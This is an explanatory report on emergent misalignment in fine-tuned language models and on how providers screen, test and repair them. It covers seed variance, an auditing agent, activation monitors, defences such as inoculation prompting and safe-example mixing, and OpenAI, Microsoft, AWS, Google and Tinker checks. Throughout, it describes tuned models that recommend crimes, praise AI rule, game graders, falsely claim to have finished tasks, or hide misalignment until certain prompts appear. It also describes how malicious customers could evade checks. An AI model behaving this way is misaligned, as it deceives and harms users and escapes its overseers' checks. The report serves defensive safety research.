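Luck affects the result of a release check even when the questions are good. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 checkpoints of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models on harmless general-purpose questions and answers, sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests, and recorded the share it fulfilled. The study therefore concerns lost refusals, not emergent misalignment.

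The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated a test on the same model, and varied more for tuned models than for the originals.

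Sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, had a less consistent effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. With longer training, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed elevated. Still, fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, which suggests that unfamiliar content does more harm than the training process itself.

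A model close to a pass mark could therefore pass or fail by chance, and a customer who fails could submit the same file again and pass. Repeating the test and averaging the results would address the variation in a model's answers but not the variation between training seeds, because two models trained on the same file can differ in how safe they are. The provider therefore has to test each tuned model, even if an earlier one made from the same data passed.

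*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends testing intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. It also recommends that providers give customers access to these checkpoints and to tools for monitoring alignment.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

An experienced reviewer would look through the training data, form a suspicion about what it might teach, and question the model accordingly, rather than run the same test on every model. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent to do this, using Claude Sonnet 4, and gave it the training data, the base model and the tuned model. The agent could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole dataset from another model, and compare the base and tuned models' replies to the same question. It could also run a test of 330 harmful requests, reword those requests to resemble the training data, and write and run its own code.

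At the end of each audit, the agent scored the job's risk from 0 to 10, where 2 or less meant minimal risk and 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic failures. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight models trained on malicious data and five trained on data they considered harmless. When they counted a score of 9 or more as a detection, the agent with all its tools detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

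The agent did much worse when it could use only one source of evidence. At the same 1% false positive rate, it detected 23.1% of malicious jobs from the training data alone, 19.4% from the harmful requests alone and 1.4% from questioning the models without seeing the data. Its advantage came largely from using what it read in the data to decide what to ask the models. But extra tools did not always help. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected only 4.2% of malicious jobs at that false positive rate.

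That erratic figure is a reason to treat the headline result with caution. The 1% false positive rate reflects one false positive in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models. Even for these five, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, and five models cannot represent the variety of real customers' jobs.

Cost is unlikely to keep providers from auditing. An audit with the two simplest tools, reading the data and questioning the models, took several minutes and cost about $1. The training itself cost $120 on average, so a provider could afford to repeat the audit. When the researchers ran ten such audits and had another agent review the reports and investigate further, the detection rate with no false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. A malicious customer who knows how these checks work may still be able to design data that evades them.

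The result probably does not apply to data submitted in good faith. The agent succeeded mostly by finding a deliberate pattern in the training data and using it on the model, and an honest customer's file contains no such pattern. The closest case in the experiment is the model trained on insecure code, which the agent detected in some audits. But all the code in that training file was insecure, which is not true of most honest customers' data.

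Egler and colleagues also sorted the models by the purpose of the data, not by how the models behaved. One of the five datasets they classed as harmless was the insecure code requested for teaching, which *Conditional misalignment* found can cause misalignment. A high risk score for the model trained on it would count as a false positive, although it would be a useful warning to the customer. The same applies when harmless data weakens a model's refusals, which the agent sometimes noticed. The researchers say that such unintended damage remains a challenge for their method.

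Other false alarms would be unfair to the customer. The agent gave high risk scores to a model trained on a scientific dataset about the role of proteins in disease, because it mistook the data for false medical information. A biotechnology company with good data could be flagged in the same way. To find out how well an auditing agent works for honest customers, researchers would have to run it on models trained on data with natural errors and compare its verdicts with how those models behave.

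### Warning signs inside the model

A provider that can observe a model's internal activity may also be able to use it to detect misalignment. The pattern that Wang and colleagues linked to morally dubious characters separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in their main comparison, and patterns of this kind could do so even when measured on a single question. That pattern was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat at programming, which had passed the standard questions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a similar measure for screening models that other people have fine-tuned, with cut-offs set using models already known to be clean or misaligned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies the idea to checkpoints saved during training.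 The main doubt is what such signals detect. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception detectors that use a model's internal activity, and both flagged at least 87% of harmless sarcasm, lines recited by an actor and answers in a game where the player has to be wrong. A model tuned to write comedy might be flagged in the same way, so for now these signals are better suited to choosing which models to test further than to deciding which ones to block.

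## Experiments on safer training methods

A provider can prevent much emergent misalignment by changing how it trains customer models, which would leave it with fewer models to reject. In experiments on small open-weight models, three such changes removed more than 90% of the misalignment that standard questions reveal. The most practical one is to mix a few hundred ordinary, well-chosen examples into the customer's training file. However, this does not correct errors in the customer's own field, and it may leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

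Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looking for methods that fine-tuning companies could realistically adopt. Their first version, from August 2025, covered four methods, and they later added a fifth, inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on the original insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then asked the resulting models Betley and colleagues' eight questions, each in three formats, along with questions from the field of the training data.

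### Penalties for changing the model

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on the customer's examples. Kaczér and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which grows as the tuned model's predictions move away from those of the original, safe model:

L = L_task + λ · D_KL

L_task is the ordinary loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the tuned model's predictions differ from the original's on the customer's text. At each point in the text, it is the sum of p · log(p / p₀) over every word fragment that could come next, where p is the tuned model's probability for that fragment and p₀ is the original's. If the models agree, the sum is zero. If the original gives two fragments a 50% chance each and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the sum is about 0.37. With λ at 0.1, the researchers' choice,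 that difference would add 0.037 to the loss, so training makes the change only if it lowers L_task by more than that.

A related method, LDIFS, penalises differences in the two models' internal activity instead of their predictions. It had almost no effect on misalignment at any strength the researchers tried.

### Supplying the bad trait during training

Preventive steering pushes the model towards bad behaviour during training and stops afterwards. To find the direction of the push, researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. They subtract the average internal activity in the helpful answers from that in the evil ones, which gives a persona vector. Kaczér and colleagues added five times this vector to the model's activity at one layer throughout training. Because the push already makes harmful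 answers more likely, training changes the parameters less in that direction, and the model behaves better once the push is removed.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when they tested the model. This sharply reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues think that because insecure code is unsurprising from an assistant described as evil, training doesn't need to change the model's general character. The control in the original experiment, in which users requested insecure code for teaching, probably worked in the same way by giving an innocent reason for the code.

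The inoculation prompt has to describe the fault. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a prompt about an assistant that writes code with subtle errors worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same name, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that changing "behave" to "respond" in one prompt made it much less effective. A provider would also have to know in advance which bad behaviour to name. On clean data, which most customers presumably have, Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance, although the model became worse at following instructions after training on one dataset.

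Other researchers intervene in the model's internal activity more selectively. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that finds a few internal features controlling misalignment and limits how much training strengthens them. The method cut misalignment by up to 95% across six fields without harming the intended task, but misalignment returned when training continued long enough. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which removes suspect directions from the model's activity during training, cut misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in one 32-billion-parameter model. According to the same paper, removing a direction can backfire when the training data is openly bad.

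Steering can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used it against two other faults, hallucination and sycophancy, in three open-weight models. General knowledge scores barely changed, but steering against hallucination cut one model's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, and steering against sycophancy raised another's from 8% to 12%. The large fall is welcome, and may mostly reverse damage that the hallucination data had done to refusals. However, a provider that tested only knowledge and coherence would have missed both changes.

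### Mixing in safe examples

A simpler remedy is to add examples of the assistant behaving well on other subjects, which the insecure-code file lacks. Kaczér and colleagues took ordinary requests and good replies from a public collection and spread them evenly through the harmful file. They settled on 5%, or about 270 extra examples in a file of 5,400.

Some good replies are more useful than others. To find them, the researchers compared an aligned model with several that they had deliberately misaligned, none of them trained on the dataset under test. They gave each candidate example a score:

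s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per word fragment of the reply, which is low if the model gives the reply a high probability. L_mis is the same average for the misaligned models, and ε is a constant that keeps a few unusually easy replies from dominating the ranking. Ignoring ε, an example with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned model scores 0.5. An example with a loss of 1.5 under both scores zero, however good the reply, because it does little to keep the model aligned during training. The loss on a high-scoring example rises as the model becomes malicious, so training on it counteracts that change.

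Many of the top-scoring replies were refusals, and training on them made models answer ordinary questions incoherently. The researchers therefore dropped replies with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. The table shows averages over the four harmful datasets, and each underlying figure comes from a single training run.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
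|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% safe examples, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% safe examples, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because the model still learned what was in the file. But a high figure is bad for an honest customer whose file contains mistakes. With selected examples mixed in, the model trained on harmful medical advice still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, as many as with no safeguard. A health company would therefore get a model that was no safer on health, though it was safer on every other subject.

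Larger models may need more safe examples. On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, misalignment without a safeguard averaged 30%. Adding selected examples at a rate of 5% reduced it to 4.5%, and adding them at 20% reduced it to 0.8%. The inoculation prompt also worked much better on this model, reducing misalignment to 4.5%. Most commercial models are probably larger still, so a provider would have to find the right amount of safe examples by experiment.

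Adding more randomly chosen examples made the smaller model less coherent, perhaps because the replies came from other models. Coherence was higher when the original model wrote the replies itself. This approach would also suit a cloud company that rents out another firm's model and has never seen the maker's safety data. For that situation, *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes having the model generate substitute safety data, which the provider mixes into the customer's file.

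### Effects on harmless tasks

A safeguard that runs on every job affects mostly harmless customers, so Kaczér and colleagues also tested three harmless tasks. The first was arithmetic in which symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign might mean subtraction. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics, which a smaller Qwen model learned through reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with arithmetic results from the hardest version of the task.

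| Training method | Altered arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| No safeguard | 38% | 42% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 45% | 88% |
| Preventive steering | 39% | 49% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 38% | 43% | 91% |
| 5% safe examples, random | 38% | 41% | 91% |
| 5% safe examples, selected | 38% | 40% | not tested |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all, because that task requires predictions very unlike the original model's. It did not hurt results in Faroese, so it is unclear how many real customers it would affect. A weaker penalty is sometimes enough. With λ at 0.03, the model trained on insecure code learned the coding task almost fully and gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. The medical model still gave misaligned answers 10% of the time at that setting, so no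 single setting would suit every customer.

Steering improved the Faroese results, and the improvement held when the researchers repeated the training five times, though they can't explain why. In reinforcement learning, steering left the model worse than before training, presumably because the model has to find good answers by itself, which is difficult while it is being steered toward evil. Mixing in safe examples was the only effective method that didn't seriously harm performance on any of the three tasks.

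### Misalignment that the safeguards may hide

These results call for caution, because *Conditional misalignment* found that mixing in good data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. The good examples in that study were not selected using Kaczér and colleagues' score, and examples selected that way might work better. But Kaczér and colleagues averaged their figures over three answer formats, which could hide misalignment that appears mainly in one format.

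Inoculated models can also misbehave under some system prompts, the standing instructions that customers write for their assistants. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless ones, including one that called it "a direct, honest assistant". In another experiment, inoculation nearly stopped a model from identifying itself as Hitler, but an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back. A provider could hardly predict which of its customers' system prompts would have this effect.

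The weakness may be smaller in other kinds of training. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has started using inoculation in training Claude, after its researchers found that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was also much lower when the training data included the reasoning behind each answer. These findings offer providers only limited reassurance, because most customers' files contain only requests and replies.

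General safety examples may also fail to prevent harm from acceptable training data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), four models trained on good answers from a research setting behaved worse in situations where privacy mattered. Adding safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one.

### Repairing a model afterwards

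A provider could instead wait for a model to fail its release check and then train it briefly on good examples. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on a GPT-4o model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after longer retraining. The model retrained on secure code also wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on health answers, so examples from the same domain as the harmful data seem to undo more of its effect.

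Later results are mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues took a small Llama model trained on dangerous medical advice and restored it by retraining it on optimistic writing about AI. A reader objected that they had not tried retraining on unrelated text, which might have worked just as well by making the model forget the bad advice. Rao and colleagues found that recovery that had seemed rapid largely disappeared once they controlled for reply length. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), retraining on harmless data worked better than steering the finished model, but it repaired the model only moderately.

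Repairing a model can also leave hidden misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after training on 10,000 good chat examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when told to put its answer in a code template. This rate is small, but the good examples outnumbered the bad ones. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. After a repair, a provider should repeat the release check with questions that resemble the customer's data and intended use.

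### Cost, defaults and consent

Computing costs are low. Adding 5% more examples adds about 5% to the training bill, or $6 on the $120 average job in Egler and colleagues' auditing experiment. Selecting the examples adds little computing time. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for the 100 customer jobs that could share them. They call the extra computation for the KL penalty negligible, but the penalty requires running the original model on every example, which by their assumptions would add about a ninth to the computation.

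The larger drawback is that the provider changes what the customer ordered. Amazon already sells a version of this openly. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service that lets customers blend their own data with data chosen by Amazon. It is meant to stop models from forgetting general skills, not to prevent misalignment. In an example from AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026), training on customer data alone improved the task score by 17 points but cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 75% to 47%. With 25% Amazon data in the mix, general knowledge accuracy stayed at 74%, but the task score rose by only 12 points.

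Mixing a small share of selected safe examples into the training data is a reasonable default for ordinary fine-tuning. Most honest customers who need this protection don't know they need it, so few would turn it on themselves. The KL penalty and steering are poor defaults because a customer with an unusual task could pay for a model that had learned nothing and not know why. Early stopping and lower learning rates add little expense, but they work much better against misalignment from insecure code than from bad advice.

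The provider should disclose any safer training method it applies by default. A customer that doesn't know about the extra examples can't explain odd results, compare two training runs properly or tell its own clients what went into the model. The provider could state the number and kind of examples without publishing them, which would make them harder for a malicious customer to work around. If it uses an inoculation prompt, it should disclose the exact wording, because the customer needs to avoid similar phrases in its system prompts.

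Customers should also be able to remove the safeguard, since some will have good reasons, such as doing research or needing a strict output format that chat examples might disrupt. The provider could require a longer release check in return. On a service such as Tinker, where the customer writes the training program, the provider can offer the safeguard only as a recipe.

For the bookkeeping firm, with 6,000 examples of old code, the default would add 300 ordinary conversations. The assistant would still learn both the firm's function names and its careless database queries from the old code. A client who asked about a tax bill would be safer, but the protection might not extend to coding tasks. The provider should therefore tell the firm in its notice that nobody has corrected the code. If the model still failed its release check, the provider could offer to retrain it on a few hundred examples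 of secure code instead of rejecting it. The firm would have to agree, because retraining might also weaken the house style it had paid for.

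## What providers' documentation says they check

OpenAI and Microsoft say they screen a customer's training data and test the tuned model before release. The fine-tuning guides from Amazon and Google describe neither step, and Thinking Machines leaves almost all of the training process to the customer. None of the five describes a test for emergent misalignment, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's harm categories would miss many of the answers that make a misaligned model dangerous.

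### Screening the training data

OpenAI will not train on a file until it has passed an automated screening, according to its developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The screening begins when the customer starts a job rather than at upload, and takes longer for large files. OpenAI also screens the separate test file. The customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. The guide doesn't give the screening criteria.

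OpenAI doesn't mention a data check in its guide to supervised fine-tuning, the kind the bookkeeping firm needs, but it evidently runs one. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer who wanted to train GPT-4.1-mini quotes a notice that rejected the training file for having "too many examples" that broke OpenAI's usage policies. The wording suggests that a file with only a few such examples can pass.

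For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI describes screening the customer's files but not the customer's grader, so a harmless set of coding tasks could pass even if the grader rewarded cheating.

Microsoft is more open about its data check. It names the four categories it checks for (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm), but not the severity at which a job fails. It does publish a four-level severity scale for the filters it runs on deployed models, and by default those filters block anything rated medium or high. One of its examples of low-severity violence is a claim that physical punishment corrects bad behaviour and does children no harm. If the data check uses the same scale and cut-off, a parenting company could train a model on thousands of replies like that.

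Microsoft runs its checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other data. It doesn't keep the training data for this purpose, and it stores only a verdict of "deployable" or "not deployable". This is good for confidentiality, but if a tuned model harmed somebody, investigators couldn't tell from the stored verdict whether the model had passed easily or only just.

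### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI tests every tuned model in the 13 categories below, each with its own pass mark.

| Category | What [OpenAI] counts |
|---|---|
| Advice | Advice or guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology that breaks the policies |
| Sensitive | Sensitive data that breaks the policies |
| Highly sensitive | Highly sensitive data that breaks the policies |
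| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury |
| Threatening harassment | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm |
| Hate | Hatred based on race, gender, religion or a similar characteristic |
| Threatening hate | The same, with violence or serious harm |
| Self-harm intent | A speaker who is harming themselves or means to |
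| Self-harm instructions | Encouragement or instructions for self-harm |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services |
| Sexual content involving minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 |

Nine of these also appear among the 13 categories of OpenAI's free content classifier. OpenAI defines the other four, which come first in the table, only by reference to its policies. Two of those four, advice and propaganda, are probably the most relevant to emergent misalignment but are also among the vaguest. OpenAI's guide also omits the pass marks and the number of questions, so a customer can't tell how rare bad answers have to be for a model to pass.

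Microsoft's release check uses the same four categories as its data check and the same approach as its tests of base models. The thresholds do not depend on the customer's filter settings, so if a publisher of crime novels had relaxed its filters on violence, its model would still have to pass the standard test.

Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run if the data or the trained model fails its harm checks. A customer whose data or model is wrongly rejected therefore loses time but not the training fee. The policy also gives Microsoft a reason to catch harmful data before training, since it pays for training any model it then rejects. In its reinforcement fine-tuning guide, OpenAI promises only not to bill customers for the time that safety tests take.

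Microsoft's documentation is less clear about which models it checks. The page that describes the two checks lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but Microsoft now also offers fine-tuning for newer OpenAI models and for open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. In its transparency note for OpenAI's models, which covers newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Microsoft says it checks both training data and outputs against thresholds customers cannot change. The note doesn't cover the models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, so it is uncertain whether customers who fine-tune those get the same checks.

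Both companies also let customers pause some jobs, and both test the resulting copy of the model before the customer can use it. Neither says whether it tests the checkpoints it routinely saves during training, although customers can use those too. In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints that score highest on the customer's validation questions. If the grader has a loophole, these may well be the three that exploit it most. OpenAI warns customers that a model may have learned to game the grader and tells them to inspect its behaviour on representative prompts before using it.

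For many customers, the provider's release check may be the only safety test anyone runs. Microsoft offers automatic deployment for OpenAI models, which puts a tuned model into service as soon as training succeeds. The evaluation tool described in Microsoft's transparency note can score a model's replies for qualities such as factual accuracy and valid formatting, but it has no safety metrics. In the same note, Microsoft warns that a model trained on narrow data may do worse on other subjects, and advises customers not to use it outside its intended scope. Its example, a model trained on sports that struggles with other topics, gives customers little reason to expect that a tuned model might recommend a crime.

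### Filters on models already in use

AWS's guide to the models that Bedrock customers can fine-tune doesn't mention checking training data or checking models before release. For customers' Nova models deployed on SageMaker, another AWS service, AWS runs classifiers on what users type and what the models reply, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Nobody at AWS reads the text. If the classifiers point to a violation of AWS's rules, AWS may ask the customer about it, and can suspend a customer who doesn't respond or comply.

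AWS designed this system to catch misuse, so it is poorly suited to the bookkeeping firm. The firm would learn of a problem only after clients had received bad answers, and only if the classifiers recognised those answers as harmful.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the process from uploading a dataset to calling the finished model, and doesn't mention a safety check. Customers can have Google evaluate the model automatically after training, but they choose what to measure, and the guide's example measures fluency. A customer who knew about emergent misalignment could presumably request a safety score the same way. Google also provides a working copy of the model from each intermediate checkpoint, unless the customer asks for only the last.

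According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers can set the thresholds of a Gemini model's content filters once the model is in use. Google also uses its own classifiers to detect abuse, and Google Cloud may keep suspicious prompts for up to 30 days while it investigates whether a customer has broken the rules.

This kind of monitoring often focuses on users' requests. OpenAI, for example, classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk, and may currently block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. Such a system would rarely flag an emergently misaligned model, because the model gives harmful answers to ordinary requests.

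AWS and Google may check more than they describe. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning omits a data check that OpenAI evidently runs, and a company may have good reasons not to publicise its defences. But customers have only the documentation to rely on when deciding how much testing to do, so a careful customer should assume that nobody else will test the model.

### Tinker's training loop

On Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, the customer's own program runs the training and defines the loss and any rewards. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company launched the service with 14 open-weight models and has since added more than 20, including its own model, Inkling. The largest model on the service has a trillion parameters. The document's summary of the year's privacy and security work covers encryption, access controls and audit logs, but does not mention screening data or testing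 tuned models.

Thinking Machines would learn less from screening than OpenAI does. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the replies in the file, so harmful replies are a bad sign. But a Tinker customer can write a loss function that makes certain replies less likely, so a batch full of harmful replies might be meant to teach the model to avoid them. To know what a batch teaches, the provider would have to understand the customer's code as well as the text.

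A release check is even harder to add to Tinker. OpenAI can withhold a finished model until it passes, but a Tinker customer's program can generate text from a model at any point during training, as reinforcement learning requires. The customer may have read thousands of the model's answers before training ends.

Thinking Machines could instead test a model when the customer downloads it or starts offering it to users through Tinker. That would be affordable, since a customer might save dozens of checkpoints but download only one or two, and the simplest audits in Egler and colleagues' experiment cost about $1 each. A malicious customer could evade the test by training the downloaded copy further on other machines. The test would still work as a warning for the bookkeeping firm, because an honest customer would have no reason to evade it.

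Thinking Machines Lab regards the size of the problem as unknown. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits and suggested questions to study, including whether narrow training causes broad changes in behaviour only when the data is deliberately harmful, or whether this could also happen by accident in ordinary fine-tuning. The company added that a better understanding of such effects would materially change how people should evaluate this kind of training.

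### The five services compared

The table covers only the checks that providers describe, so a check may exist even where the entry is "none described". It leaves out Together AI, Fireworks and Mistral, whose practices may differ.

| Service | Data check | Release check | Harm categories | Who can adjust the checks | Can customers download the tuned model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 13 for the release check; not given for the data check | OpenAI sets the pass marks | Not stated |
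| Microsoft | Yes, for OpenAI models | Yes, for OpenAI models | 4 for both checks | Microsoft only | No, for catalogue models rented by usage; otherwise not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock | None described | None described | None described | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google Cloud | None described | Only an optional evaluation | Customer chooses the measure | Customer | Not stated |
| Tinker | None described | None described | None described | Not stated | Yes |

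The last column matters because, when a better test appears, a provider can retest a model it still hosts but cannot recall a downloaded copy.

### Which bad answers the categories would catch

The next table matches answers typical of misaligned models to the categories that OpenAI and Microsoft publish. Most of the answers come from the experiments described earlier. The matches are partly guesswork, since the companies' classifiers or reviewers might apply the definitions differently.

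| Bad answer | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's categories |
|---|---|---|
| An unhappy wife should consider hiring a hitman | Illicit, violence | Violence |
| A Ponzi scheme is a quick way to make money | Illicit | None |
| A client who can't pay her tax bill should commit fraud | Illicit | None |
| AI should enslave humans | Possibly propaganda | Possibly violence |
| AI should govern because humans decide badly | Possibly propaganda | None |
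| A bored user should try some expired pills | Possibly advice or self-harm | Possibly self-harm |
| A wrong dose of a common medicine | Possibly advice | None |
| A false claim to have finished a task | None | None |
| Code with an undisclosed security hole | None | None |

Both lists cover open encouragement of violence. OpenAI's also covers advice to break the law, while Microsoft's covers such advice only if the crime is violent. OpenAI's list therefore protects the bookkeeping firm's client better, at least if the test happens to produce an answer like the one she received.

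Praise for AI rule is harder to classify. Neither company's definition of hate seems to cover it, because both concern hatred of particular groups and these answers are about humanity as a whole. Microsoft's definition of severe violence includes references to forced labour, which might cover a demand to enslave humans, but a polite argument that machines would govern better contains no such reference. That argument could count as propaganda under OpenAI's list, depending on whether OpenAI's policies treat it as a forbidden ideology.

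Whether advice is reckless often depends on facts that the categories don't address. Microsoft rates advice on how to harm oneself as medium severity, but rates descriptions of accidental self-harm as safe. A suggestion that a bored user take expired pills could get either rating, because the user isn't trying to get hurt. A wrong dose stated in a calm, professional tone would probably pass Microsoft's check. OpenAI's advice category might catch it, but the definition doesn't make clear whether advice can break the policies just by being wrong.

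AWS's *Responsible use* gives the guidelines Amazon follows in developing its first-generation Nova models. They cover malware and, on one reading of an ambiguous sentence, misinformation that endangers people's health or livelihood. But Amazon applies them to the original models and doesn't describe using them to test a customer's tuned version.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has a category for deception. This may be the most serious omission, because training on insecure code and training with a faulty grader both made models more deceptive in the experiments described earlier. A false claim to have finished a task contains no violent, sexual or hateful language, and a grader would need information about whether the task was finished to flag it.

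Adding categories would not be enough, because tests can only reveal bad answers to the questions they include, and neither company publishes its questions. With a separate pass mark for each category, a model that gave a few bad answers in each of several categories might still pass, and OpenAI doesn't mention a limit on the total. Neither company describes comparing the tuned model with its base model, which would show a general decline even if no single category looked alarming.

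### Misaligned models that OpenAI's service released

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and then queried the tuned models through it. The training file must therefore have passed whatever screening OpenAI applied, and the models must have passed any release check.

A lack of suitable categories can't fully explain this, because some of the models' answers, such as the advice to hire a hitman, clearly fall under the current headings for violence and illicit acts. OpenAI's test may have included too few ordinary questions, or its pass marks may have been lenient. The checks may also have been narrower in early 2025 than the current guide suggests, or OpenAI may have made an exception for researchers.

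The choice of questions is a plausible explanation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that in its replication, GPT-4o trained on insecure code still refused nearly all harmful requests, so a test made up mainly of such requests would have detected almost no problems.

These experiments show that a broadly misaligned model could pass OpenAI's checks even when every example in its training file was bad. An honest customer's file, with flawed examples scattered among sound ones, would presumably have been even less likely to be flagged. The experiments can't show how often the checks fail, because researchers couldn't measure any model that OpenAI blocked.

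More recently, OpenAI's data filter missed some of the corrupting examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment. None of the experiments described above tested the current release check in a comparable way. Researchers have little time left to do so at OpenAI, which stops accepting training jobs in January 2027.

OpenAI's guides don't mention retesting models that customers have already trained, which the company plans to keep available until it retires their base models. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4o, the model in which researchers first found emergent misalignment. It gave new customers until the end of March to sign up. Anyone who fine-tuned GPT-4o there after that depended on Microsoft's four categories, which cover less of the problem than OpenAI's 13.

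## Customers' reports of blocked fine-tuning jobs

Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft have complained since at least December 2023 that safety checks stop harmless fine-tuning jobs. Most of the complaints are posts on the companies' own forums. Several are convincing, and an OpenAI employee has conceded that some blocks are mistakes. But the posts can't show how often the checks block harmless jobs, and nobody has linked any of the complaints to emergent misalignment.

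### Files that OpenAI would not train on

In 2024 an academic tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. Some of the examples contained crude language, and OpenAI's data check rejected the file, although OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. The academic described the problem in a forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. OpenAI's support team suggested removing problematic examples and screening the data with the company's free content classifier. But the rejection notice didn't list the examples at fault, and dropping data would have spoiled the comparison with earlier models. When support encouraged another attempt, the academic submitted SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of tweets labelled by stance, and OpenAI rejected that too. The second rejection is unusually good evidence because anyone can read the dataset.

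Others in the thread found that the free classifier did not reliably predict the result of the data check. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the classifier flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the rest. Another submitted some flagged examples, and OpenAI accepted them.

A customer who also posted in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* had to cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI would accept it. The customer wrote a script to delete duplicates and any line that scored above 0.001, out of a maximum of 1, in any of the classifier's categories, but still had to manually remove a few lines that mentioned politics. Some of the 105 deleted lines may have been duplicates, but 15 examples is far below the 50 that OpenAI suggests.

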